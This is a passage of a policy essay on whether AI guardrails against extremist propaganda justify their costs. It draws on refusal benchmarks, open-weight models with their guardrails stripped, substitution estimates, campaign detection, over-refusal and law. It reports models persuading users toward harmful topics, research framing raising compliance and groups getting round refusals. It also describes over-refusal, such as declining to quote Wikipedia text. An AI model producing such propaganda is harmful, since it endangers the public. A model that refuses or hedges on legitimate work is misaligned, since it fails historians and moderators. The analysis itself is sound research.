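The harmful category is only a rough guide to how models respond to requests for extremist propaganda. In one closely related example, Gemini 2.5 Pro argued that a reluctant listener should consider joining Islamic State, but most of the topics were crimes with no ideology attached. A manifesto's claims about a hostile out-group may have more in common with the conspiracy theories and controversial opinions, on which most models produced arguments when asked. The models also wrote replies in a conversation rather than complete texts for publication. The instructions described the exercise as a research study, which may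 have made the models more likely to comply.

These results were soon out of date. The researchers told the companies about their findings, and Google began work on the problem. Kowal, Timm and colleagues report in *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (2025) that by August 2025 the latest version of Gemini 2.5 attempted persuasion on extreme topics at a rate more than 50 percentage points lower than earlier versions. (Some earlier version must therefore have had a far higher rate than the one that scored about 30%.) In preliminary tests, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made almost no attempts on the clearly harmful topics.

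These later results are encouraging for premise 5 because they suggest that a developer can make a hosted model refuse most blatant requests of this kind within months of somebody measuring the problem. They don't show how today's models behave, or how any of these models would respond to a request for a manifesto that doesn't call for a crime.

### What the terrorism benchmarks measure

The best-known figures on guardrails and terrorism come from the pilot of a new benchmark that Tech Against Terrorism published in July 2026. The organisation graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, according to *Guardrails Under Test* by its director, Adam Hadley (2026). Each request was a single question in English with no follow-up.

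The models refused in 57% of cases. In another 15% they warned that the request was dangerous but answered it. Counting those warnings as refusals would have put the refusal rate at 72%. To judge whether an answer was useful, the organisation compared it with the results of equivalent web searches. About a third of all responses gave a would-be attacker meaningful help beyond what the searches found.

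Models complied with the same requests 17% of the time when the stated purpose was harmful and 42% of the time when it was research. For bomb-making instructions this is a weakness, because the answer is equally dangerous whoever receives it. The purpose matters more for propaganda, because historians and moderators do ask about it for research, and a model that ignored their reasons would refuse them along with the extremists.

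Refusal rates also varied by topic. Models refused about 80% of requests about explosives, but only about a third of those about edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons or acquiring firearms. They complied with roughly two-thirds of requests about operational security (how to avoid detection) and about planning by AI agents. Hadley thinks developers built their guardrails around the questions they expected. According to an article on GNET, AI companies concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and AI systems that escape control, and pay too little attention to terrorists.

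If that is right, propaganda may be among the neglected subjects, but the pilot is not evidence of it. Its headline figures cover weapons, attack planning and avoiding detection, not propaganda, so they don't show that models refuse 57% of requests for manifestos.

The 57% refusal rate is an average over models, 23 of them open-weight, and doesn't account for how many people use each one, so it isn't the rate a typical user would see. Claude and Falcon3, a model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, so a user of either would have seen more refusals than average. Hadley calls the pilot's figures a lower bound on the problem because a real user would ask again after a refusal. That is reasonable for a persistent user of these models, but many users try only once, on a popular hosted service.

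In October the organisation reported a much larger test, described in CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*, of more than 130 models on hundreds of requests that someone plotting an attack might make. Three in five models failed. A model failed if it scored below 90 out of 100 or gave one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject, even if it refused almost everything else.

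That is a sensible standard for instructions but would be a poor one for propaganda, where a single extra text usually makes no difference.

People can remove the guardrails from open-weight models. In the July pilot, two open-weight models without them complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Anadolu Ajansı's *Güvenlik önlemleri kaldırılan 5 yapay zeka modelinden 3'ü terörle ilgili testleri geçemedi*, a Turkish news report on the October run, gives the example of Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 97 out of 100 in its original form and about 3 without its guardrails. It adds that altered models gave detailed answers about radicalisation, attacks and terrorist financing. Llama 3.1 8B was also one of the models that almost always refused in FAR.AI's test, so a good refusal score for an open-weight model is weak evidence of what a determined person could do with it.

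### What happens after a refusal

Refusal rates would settle premise 5 only if refused users gave up. Some of them will switch to another model or source that supplies the same thing, which is called substitution. Allowing for it, the harm that guardrails avert is:

harm averted = *H* × *g* × *r* × *s*

- *H* is the harm that models would add without guardrails;
- *g* is the share of that harm that would pass through guarded models;
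- *r* is the refusal rate for the requests behind it;
- *s* is the share of refused users who do not go elsewhere.

The last three multiplied together give *p*, the share of the harm that guardrails prevent, so one low value is enough to make *p* low. A model that refuses every extremist request prevents no harm if everyone it refuses gets the same text from another model.

The refusal rate in the formula is also lower than the rate measured in single-question tests, because people can ask again. If a model refused 80% of the time and a user made five independent attempts, the model would refuse all five only 33% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that refuses a request once is likely to refuse a similar one. Repeated attempts also give the host more opportunities to notice the account and close it.

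A refusal can still prevent harm when the user turns to another source. If the user copies an old manifesto instead, the refusal has averted whatever harm the model would have added, because *H* excludes the harm that existing texts would have done anyway. A refusal also averts some harm if the user then writes a worse text by hand or reaches fewer readers. The benefit disappears completely only when the user finds a source as good as the refused model, and for most propaganda another language model is good enough.

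### A casual user and a determined group

How much substitution matters depends on who is asking. Imagine a casual user who is drawn to an extremist movement and asks the chatbot already on his phone for a pamphlet, or for arguments that his anger is justified. He has no particular plan and little technical knowledge. A determined group, by contrast, wants to publish in several languages for years, and one of its members can run a model on the group's own computer. All the values in this example are assumptions:

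| | Casual user | Determined group |
|---|---|---|
| Share of harm that would pass through guarded models (*g*) | 90% | 30% |
| Refusal rate, allowing for repeated attempts (*r*) | 80% | 50% |
| Share who do not go elsewhere (*s*) | 60% | 5% |
| Share of added harm averted (*p*) | 43% | 0.75% |

Under these assumptions, guardrails prevent a share of the harm from casual users that is more than 50 times as large as the share they prevent from determined groups. Better refusals would hardly narrow the gap. If guarded models refused every request, guardrails would prevent 54% of the harm from casual users but only 1.5% of the harm from determined groups. The share for groups would stay low because most of their work would never pass through a guarded model, and 95% of the work that did would move elsewhere.

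None of the studies above followed people after a refusal, so the 60% and the 5% are guesses. The 5% is easier to defend because the group has a lasting reason to find another model, and Musser's cost model suggests that switching would cost it little. The true figure for casual users could be much higher or lower than 60%. Many people give up on a task when the first attempt fails, but trying a second chatbot takes only a minute, and a friend or a forum may recommend one that complies.

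The overall value of *p* also depends on how much of the harm each kind of user causes. If casual users account for 20% of the added harm and determined groups for 80%, guardrails avert about 9% of the total. If the proportions are reversed, they avert about 35%. If unguarded models would add one attack every ten years (also an invented number), guardrails would prevent one attack about every 108 years in the first case and about every 29 years in the second.

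Someone who wants to flood the internet with text in several languages is more like the determined group, which guardrails barely affect. The casual user is more likely to want a conversation, or a single text for himself and a few friends. Premise 5 is therefore weakest for mass production, the danger that gives the argument about manifestos its name. It is stronger for private conversations that harden the views of an isolated sympathiser, who may never look for another model because nobody has told him he needs one.

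The boundary between these users is not always clear. Boko Haram is a determined group, but its AI units relied on popular hosted models and often got round the models' refusals. For groups like this, *g* may be well above 30%, at least while hosted models are better or more convenient than the alternatives, but the refusal rate may be below 50%. Using a hosted service also leaves records that running a model privately would not.

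Tech Against Terrorism favours intervening where companies distribute and evaluate open-weight models, rather than banning the models. Hadley wants developers to test, before releasing a model, whether people could remove its guardrails, and to publish the results. He also wants companies that host open-weight models for paying customers to check those who use versions without guardrails on a large scale. These measures could raise *g*, because more of the available models would have either a working guardrail or a host that checks its customers. They would not affect copies that people have already downloaded.

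### Detecting campaigns instead

In *AI Propaganda Factories with Language Models* (2025), the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik concludes from the same difficulty that defenders should put less effort into restricting access to models and more into detecting propaganda campaigns and disrupting the infrastructure that coordinates them.

In an experiment, Olejnik gave political personas to small language models that run on ordinary hardware and had them write messages and replies. Software evaluated the writing without human raters. The models stayed in character well enough to run an influence operation. The persona affected what they wrote more than the choice of model did, so an operator who lost access to one model could give the same persona to another. When the models had to answer counter-arguments, they kept more closely to their personas' ideologies and wrote more extreme content.

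Olejnik sees this consistency as an opportunity for detection. A person who runs an account has moods, changes the subject and sometimes concedes a point, whereas an automated persona keeps returning to the same positions. Investigators could spot that regularity by reading whole conversations rather than single posts, and they could also look for groups of accounts that act together. Neither method depends on which model wrote the text, so both work equally well against a model that nobody can withdraw from use.

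This case is convincing when applied to the determined group. Under the assumptions above, refusals would avert less than 1% of the group's harm, so campaign detection would be more useful if it averted even slightly more. Detection also targets distribution, which is harder for a propagandist to replace than a model. But the experiment was about political influence on social media, where a campaign has many accounts and public posts to detect. A lone attacker with one manifesto does not coordinate with anyone, and sympathisers who share texts in a closed channel may never come to a platform's attention.

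Campaign detection is even less likely to catch private conversations with a chatbot, which involve no posts and no network of accounts. Usually only the host can notice them. For casual users, then, campaign detection is a poor replacement for guardrails. A refusal makes the text a little harder to get, and knowing that a company may review the account gives some people a reason not to ask again. These obstacles are worth having even if they stop only people with a weak interest, because some of those people might have become more committed if the model had answered.

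Hosts can also help find influence campaigns. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how an investigation of AI-generated social media posts led to a much larger operation, which included a supposed research institute in Israel, a website full of copied academic work and an index of countries' "sovereignty" that favoured Russia. OpenAI banned the accounts behind it. The campaign was not extremist propaganda and had apparently reached only small audiences, but it shows that account monitoring can uncover operations that refusals would not, since little of the material would have looked dangerous as a single request.

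If the operators had run a model on their own computers, OpenAI would have had no accounts to investigate. Refusals may therefore make monitoring less useful, because a propagandist whose requests keep failing has a reason to move to a model that nobody monitors. A host that sometimes let a suspicious user continue would learn more, but it would also be supplying the propaganda. The case for refusing is stronger with a casual user, who may give up after a refusal and rarely leads to a larger network.

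Monitoring also prevents harm only if somebody acts on what it finds, and in the Tumbler Ridge case OpenAI did not alert the police.

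## What guardrails cost and when they are justified

Premise 6 is that guardrails prevent more harm than they cause. The harm they cause, *C*, falls mostly on people who were never going to help a terrorist, such as a historian whose request a model refuses or a user whose conversation company staff read. Researchers have measured a few of these harms, but not among the people who probably bear most of them.

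### Refusing the wrong people

Over-refusal is when a model refuses a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful one. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), researchers asked models including GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek to repeat Wikipedia text on social issues, and the models sometimes declined. One answer described the passage as containing derogatory stereotypes about protected groups and offered a paraphrase without them. GPT-5 in particular objected to claims about real people or events that it could not verify, though not consistently. Other refusals cited the passage's length or legal risks such as defamation.

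A paraphrase without the demeaning language is no use to a historian who is quoting a Nazi pamphlet to show how demeaning it was. Historians of extremism and content moderators also handle much harsher material than Wikipedia, so models probably refuse their requests more often. Nobody seems to have measured how often models refuse these groups, novelists or people who work in counter-extremism programmes. Tech Against Terrorism's July pilot did include requests that gave research as the purpose, but those requests concerned weapons and attack planning, where a refusal is easier to defend.

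Guardrails also hinder users in ways that refusal counts miss. *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books* (2026) found that models seldom refuse questions about restricted books but do add warnings and hedge their answers. How much they do so varies with the type of book and depends heavily on how the user frames the question. If a novelist asks for a fanatic's speech and gets a weak one with a moral at the end, the model has not refused, but the novelist still has to write the speech.

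People with legitimate requests can switch to another model too, which reduces *C* just as it reduces the harm that guardrails avert. But a moderator's employer may allow only approved tools, and a university may forbid models without guardrails. Because a propagandist doesn't face such rules, some guardrails may delay the moderator for longer than the propagandist.

### Who decides what is extremist

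*Closing the Gap* (Heath, 2026) compares how AI companies and governments deal with terrorism. OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5.5 lists extremism as a category of disallowed content, and Anthropic's report for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 mentions it as a test scenario, but neither defines the word. Without a definition, outsiders cannot easily check whether a model treats similar texts from the left and the right alike. For example, a demand for mass deportations may be extremist under one definition and ordinary campaigning under another.

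In the Dolma study by Nikolaev and Mattheis, nearly half of the supposedly extremist texts that Mattheis checked were neither extremist nor hateful. The misclassified texts included partisan writing and foreign political arguments. This suggests that a filter would make many of its mistakes on political speech, and more of them in countries that its makers know little about, but it does not prove a bias towards either side.

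Such mistakes matter more when a few companies supply most of the models people use. Nearly all the large AI developers or their parent companies belong to the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry body through which platforms share information about terrorist content. Sharing makes enforcement more effective, but it could spread one company's bad judgment to the others.

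Open-weight models limit this power, because people can use them without any company's permission. Some critics say both that guardrails are useless, because unguarded models are everywhere, and that guardrails silence people. The easier it is to find another model, the weaker the second complaint becomes.

### Surveillance

A host that monitors accounts has to examine what people write in private. In its summary of Byman and Subrahmanian's brief, CSIS expects AI to improve counter-terrorism tools and increase surveillance risks.

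Because propagandists are rare, a monitoring system can flag far more innocent people than propagandists. In an example with invented numbers, a service has 100 million users, of whom 1,000 want to produce extremist propaganda. Its monitoring system detects 90% of them and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the other users. It flags 900 propagandists and about 100,000 innocent people. Staff who reviewed every flagged account would read the conversations of about 111 innocent people for each propagandist they found.

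Those innocent people would include many who study extremism for a living. If the host also reported flagged accounts to the police, a mistake could do much more harm than a refused request. But a host that never reports anyone will stay silent about real threats too, as OpenAI did before the Tumbler Ridge shooting.

### Money and attention

Sceptics in terrorism studies point out that officials who prepare for AI-enabled terrorism have less time and money for other threats. They also have historical reasons for caution. The fear that terrorists would obtain weapons of mass destruction helped to justify the invasion of Iraq in 2003. In 2009 President Obama warned that terrorists could cause mass disruption with a few keystrokes. Yet researchers still cannot confidently attribute any destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation, and terrorists have meanwhile killed people with knives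 and vehicles.

Whether guardrails take resources from other counter-terrorism work depends on who funds them. A company that trains its model to refuse does not take money from the police, although its safety staff could have spent the time on requests about weapons instead. Heath, who tests models for OpenAI and Anthropic as a consultant, wants governments to do more, including continuously funding permanent units to assess the terrorist risks of AI. Those units would compete directly with other counter-terrorism work for money.

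### Weighing expected harm against cost

An example shows how large *H* has to be before *p* × *H* exceeds *C*. All its numbers are invented.

Suppose that preventing an average attack is worth $50 million, and that each wrong refusal costs a user $2 in lost time. A narrow guardrail refuses only to compose promotional extremist text. Across all hosted models, it costs $800,000 a year to run and wrongly refuses 100,000 requests. A broad guardrail refuses to discuss extremism at all. It costs the same to run but wrongly refuses 50 million requests, because far more people ask about extremism for school, work or general interest than want to promote it.

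| | Narrow guardrail | Broad guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost (*C*) | $1 million | $100.8 million |
| Attacks it must prevent to break even | 1 every 50 years | 2 a year |
| Attacks that models would have to add (*H*), if guardrails avert 35% | 1 every 17 years | 6 a year |
| Attacks that models would have to add (*H*), if guardrails avert 9% | 1 every 5 years | 22 a year |

The 35% comes from the earlier example in which casual users cause most of the added harm, and the 9% from the one in which determined groups do. So if unguarded models would add one attack every ten years, the narrow guardrail is worth having in the first case but not the second. The broad guardrail isn't worth having in either, because even if it prevented every added attack, unguarded models would have to add two a year to justify it.

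The narrow guardrail passes a cost-benefit test by a small margin. In the favourable case it saves about $1.7 million a year and costs $1 million, so its net benefit would disappear if it introduced a political bias that society would pay $700,000 a year to avoid. If models would add only one attack every hundred years, the benefit falls to about $170,000 a year, and only a guardrail that cost less than that could be justified.

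Nobody knows *H* to within a factor of ten, and an error that large is enough to reverse the result of this method. The method also counts 25 million small annoyances as equal to one attack, and many people would object that no number of wasted minutes can outweigh a murder. But the same people accept some deaths on the roads so that everyone can travel faster, so they do make such trade-offs when they don't have to state them explicitly.

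### Mill and the corn-dealer

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society may use force against someone only to prevent harm to others. He thought a newspaper should be free to print the opinion that corn-dealers starve the poor, but that the state may punish someone who shouts it to an angry mob outside a corn-dealer's house or hands it round there on a placard. In front of the mob, the same opinion becomes what Mill called a "positive instigation to some mischievous act".

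Under this principle, we need to know who will receive a text and what they are about to do. A manifesto on a public website resembles the newspaper article. A text written for a chat group that has chosen a target and a date is much closer to the placard. The same is true of a chatbot's praise for a user who has just described plans for an attack, even though the audience is one person rather than a mob.

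A request for a manifesto usually doesn't show which situation the model is in, so Mill's principle gives little support to refusing all such requests. The principle fits a guardrail that responds to signs of imminent violence in the conversation, whether or not the text is ideological. Also, Mill was writing about punishment and social pressure, and a company that declines to write something does not punish anyone.

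A manifesto may stay online for years until it reaches a reader who is ready to act, and neither its author nor its host will know when that happens. One can argue that the internet has therefore weakened the distinction between the newspaper and the mob, but the same was true of books. If we treated every text like a placard handed to a mob because some future reader might be dangerous, the principle would protect almost nothing that extremists write, and it would also fail to protect much of what other angry people write.

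If language models add little to the extremist writing people can already get, the case for guardrails based on preventing harm is weaker, but it still stands. Suppressing a published manifesto that adds nothing to what its readers already have prevents no harm, so Mill would see no reason to interfere. But a person who hands placards to a mob is still instigating violence, even if somebody else is handing out the same ones.

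### Precaution

A supporter of guardrails might say that we should not wait for a reliable estimate of *H*, because some of the harm would be irreversible. The 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment contains a well-known version of this principle, which holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage.

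That version requires the threat to be serious or irreversible and the measure to be cost-effective. An attack is both serious and irreversible for its victims, but precaution is most convincing when the worst outcome is one we could not recover from, as might be true of an engineered disease. A model that writes propaganda could contribute to many terrible attacks, but nobody has described a plausible way for manifestos alone to cause a catastrophe on that scale.

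The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that strong forms of the precautionary principle forbid everything, because precautions carry risks too. If a state required language models to refuse requests for extremist writing to prevent a possible wave of attacks, a later government could use the same controls against its opponents. Both risks are uncertain and hard to reverse, so we cannot decide which to prevent on precaution alone.

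Precaution can justify a preference for measures that impose little burden and that a company can undo. A company that hosts a model can loosen its refusals later if they turn out to be useless, but it cannot take back a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Precaution also supports gathering evidence. The case for precaution holds if marginal uplift appears small but the evidence is poor. It becomes much weaker if good evidence shows that the uplift is small, and four years of chatbots without an obvious surge in attacks is at least some evidence of that.

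### The duty not to write it oneself

A ghostwriter can refuse to write a racist manifesto without believing that the refusal will save anyone, since the client may soon hire someone else. Many people would still say the ghostwriter was right, because writing it would have been wrong even if others were willing to.

The philosopher Bernard Williams gave a similar example in 1973. George, a chemist who needs work, receives an offer from a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. If he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take the job and do more harm. Someone who considers only consequences would tell George to accept. Williams thought this reasoning left out the special responsibility each of us has for our own actions, as opposed to other people's.

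If this duty applies to AI developers, it does not depend on *H*, *p* or substitution, so it would hold even if marginal uplift were zero. It also requires less than the other grounds might. A company that declines to write promotional extremist text does not have to stop users from getting it elsewhere, refuse to explain it, or report anyone who asks for it.

But George would do the work himself, whereas a developer does not write a model's answers. That excuse is weaker for a developer than for a pen maker, because the developer trains the model to compose arguments, is paid for what it writes, and can choose which requests it declines. The excuse is more convincing for a developer who has published an open-weight model and has no part in what a stranger later does with an altered copy.

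A second objection is that the duty is self-indulgent, because it lets the company avoid complicity while a novelist or a trainer of moderators goes without a useful text. This is a good objection to a clumsy rule but a weaker one to a careful rule, since the duty forbids promoting extremism, and someone who writes a villain's speech for a novel is not promoting the villain's cause. The model still has to distinguish promoting extremism from depicting it, so basing guardrails on this duty does not avoid the problem of over-refusal.

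### Guardrails from narrow to broad

The grounds support some guardrails much better than others.

| Guardrail | Main cost to legitimate users | Effect on a determined group |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to compose promotional extremist text | Obstructs some fiction, translations and training samples | Small, because the group can use another model |
| Refusing the whole subject | Obstructs research, teaching, journalism and moderation | Hardly any greater |
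| Filtering by stated purpose | Users have to explain themselves | Almost none, because the group can lie |
| Monitoring accounts | Staff may read private conversations | Can expose the group if it uses a hosted model |
| Restricting the release of weights | Obstructs independent research and private use | Affects future models only |

Of these measures, refusing to compose promotional extremist text has the best support. It is the only one that the duty not to write such text requires, and its drawbacks are small enough for it to pass the break-even test under fairly modest assumptions about *H*. The refusal should not extend to summaries, criticism or historical explanation, because the case for it depends on allowing them.

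None of the grounds supports refusing to discuss extremism altogether. That would block many more legitimate requests while preventing little additional harm, since a sympathiser can already read about a movement's beliefs in an encyclopedia. It might even do some harm, because a confused teenager whose question about a conspiracy theory is refused may ask a forum instead, and experiments have found that conversations with models can lead people to give up such beliefs.

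Filtering requests by the user's stated purpose is more reasonable for ideological text than for attack planning. Anyone can claim to be a historian, but a liar gains little if the marginal uplift is small, and honest historians get text that the model would otherwise have refused. Some casual users also won't think to lie. Companies could ask researchers for proof of their work, but this would favour people at universities over novelists and volunteers, who may have no institution to vouch for them.

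Monitoring is easier to justify for signs of planned violence than for ideology. Naming a target and a date gives the host the kind of specific reason to look more closely at a user that Mill's principle requires, but asking for a pamphlet usually does not. Monitoring for coordinated accounts falls somewhere in between, because it can often start with patterns of activity rather than one person's views.

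The argument about manifestos does not support restricting the release of model weights. Models that write competent propaganda are already on many people's computers, and withholding the next one would not remove them. What a future model could do in biology or cyberattacks could still justify restrictions, but that argument would require separate evidence.

### A company's rule and a legal mandate

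A developer that voluntarily adopts one of these rules decides what its own product will write. If the rule is too strict, customers can leave, and the company can correct the rule. A legal mandate applies to every developer in the country, so it removes some of the alternatives that limit the burden on users. It would also prevent more of the harm that language models add, because more of the people seeking extremist writing would have to use guarded models.

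The duty not to write extremist text concerns only one's own conduct, so it cannot justify a mandate. Mill's principle could justify one only for something close to incitement. A mandate to refuse lawful ideological writing would therefore need good evidence that *H* is large. Nobody has that evidence, and in the United States the mandate would probably also be unconstitutional.

Governments can instead require developers to assess risks, or put duties on whoever distributes the text. Heath notes that platforms in the EU must remove terrorist content within an hour of an alert from the authorities. That rule applies whether a person or a model wrote the content, and it does not affect a historian's private request to a chatbot.

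### Where the law stands

The EU has gone furthest in regulating general-purpose models. Its AI Act puts binding duties on their developers, and a code of practice from July 2025 describes how to meet them. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU releases final code of practice for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that the code is voluntary, but that companies that do not follow it must show compliance another way and may face closer scrutiny.

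Only developers of models with "systemic risk", broadly the most advanced ones, have to consider the code's safety chapter (*Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security*, 2025). According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, these developers must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights.

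Heath points out that the code does not list terrorism as a separate risk. A large campaign of machine-written extremist propaganda could plausibly count as harmful manipulation, but one sympathiser's request for a pamphlet would fit that category less easily. The chapter also leaves out smaller models, many of which write well enough for propaganda.

These duties have been enforceable since 2 August 2026. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) confirms that developers of the most advanced models must address harmful manipulation, among other risks, and that chatbots must now tell users they are talking to an AI. This disclosure rule may do little to reduce persuasion, since people who knew they were talking to a model still changed their minds. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the European Commission can evaluate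 models, restrict access to them, and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

In the United States, the measure closest to this subject is H.R. 1736, the Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act, which the House of Representatives passed by voice vote on 19 November 2025. The bill (*Congressional Record*, 2025) would require the Secretary of Homeland Security to give Congress six annual assessments of how terrorists use generative AI. Each would analyse the previous year's attempts to spread violent extremist messages, radicalise and recruit people, or develop weapons such as chemical and biological ones. The department would have to publish the unclassified part of each assessment and protect privacy and civil liberties.

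The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 1736, Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act* (2025) found that the bill would impose no mandate on the private sector, which includes AI developers, and estimated that it would cost less than $500,000 up to 2030. Precaution is a good reason for this kind of measure, because the measure is cheap and would produce evidence about propaganda as well as weapons. Its main weakness is that a list of incidents cannot show what would have happened without AI. The Senate referred the bill to a committee the day after the House vote, and LegiScan's *Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act* (2025) listed no later action as of September 2026.

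President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), concerns the cyber capabilities of advanced models and does not mention extremist text. It tells agencies to measure how well these models can carry out cyber operations. It also sets up a voluntary arrangement in which developers can give the government access to such models up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. It rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence for new models.

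Congress may go further. Stan's (2026) *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* describes a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Depending on its wording, a duty of care could lead companies to refuse extremist text for fear of lawsuits, even if the law never mentions such text. The pressure on Congress comes mainly from concern about attack planning. CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* reports that the incoming chair of the Senate Homeland Security Committee is preparing hearings after government investigators got the four most-used AI platforms to produce proposals for an attack.

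Governments could also restrict exports of a model. Heath notes that the US and EU countries can already control exports of technology that might help terrorists, but found no public case in which they had used this power on an AI model for that reason. Heath treats the temporary export controls that the US imposed on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 as a contrasting case.

### Guardrails for particular movements

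Heath found that none of the main risk frameworks at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind treats terrorism and violent extremism as a separate risk. The companies use those frameworks to decide which dangers to test most thoroughly. Heath recommends regular tests for terrorist misuse and a system for sharing what companies and governments learn about it.

Czerwinsky and Macdonald make similar recommendations in the second part of their VOX-Pol series, published in October 2026, but they mainly criticise the guardrails themselves. They argue that generic guardrails miss much of what extremists make because they screen for obvious names, slogans and incitement. For example, a cute cartoon of a mass murderer with a number written across it may contain nothing that a general filter would detect.

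They want developers to test models separately for the language, symbols and habits of each type of extremist, and to publish the results. They also want AI companies and social media platforms to routinely share warning signs, with help from outside researchers and people who work to prevent violence. Those researchers often know about small websites whose owners would never join an industry scheme.

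Better knowledge of each movement could reduce over-refusal as well as help filters catch more propaganda, because a filter that can interpret a forum's slang is less likely to mistake a researcher's question for a member's post. But it would also let companies act on milder and more ambiguous material, where people disagree most about what is extremist. A joke that one moderator recognises as a tribute to a killer may look to another like ordinary bad taste. Developers who follow this advice would therefore need to publish their definitions, how often they wrongly refuse people, and how much propaganda they catch.
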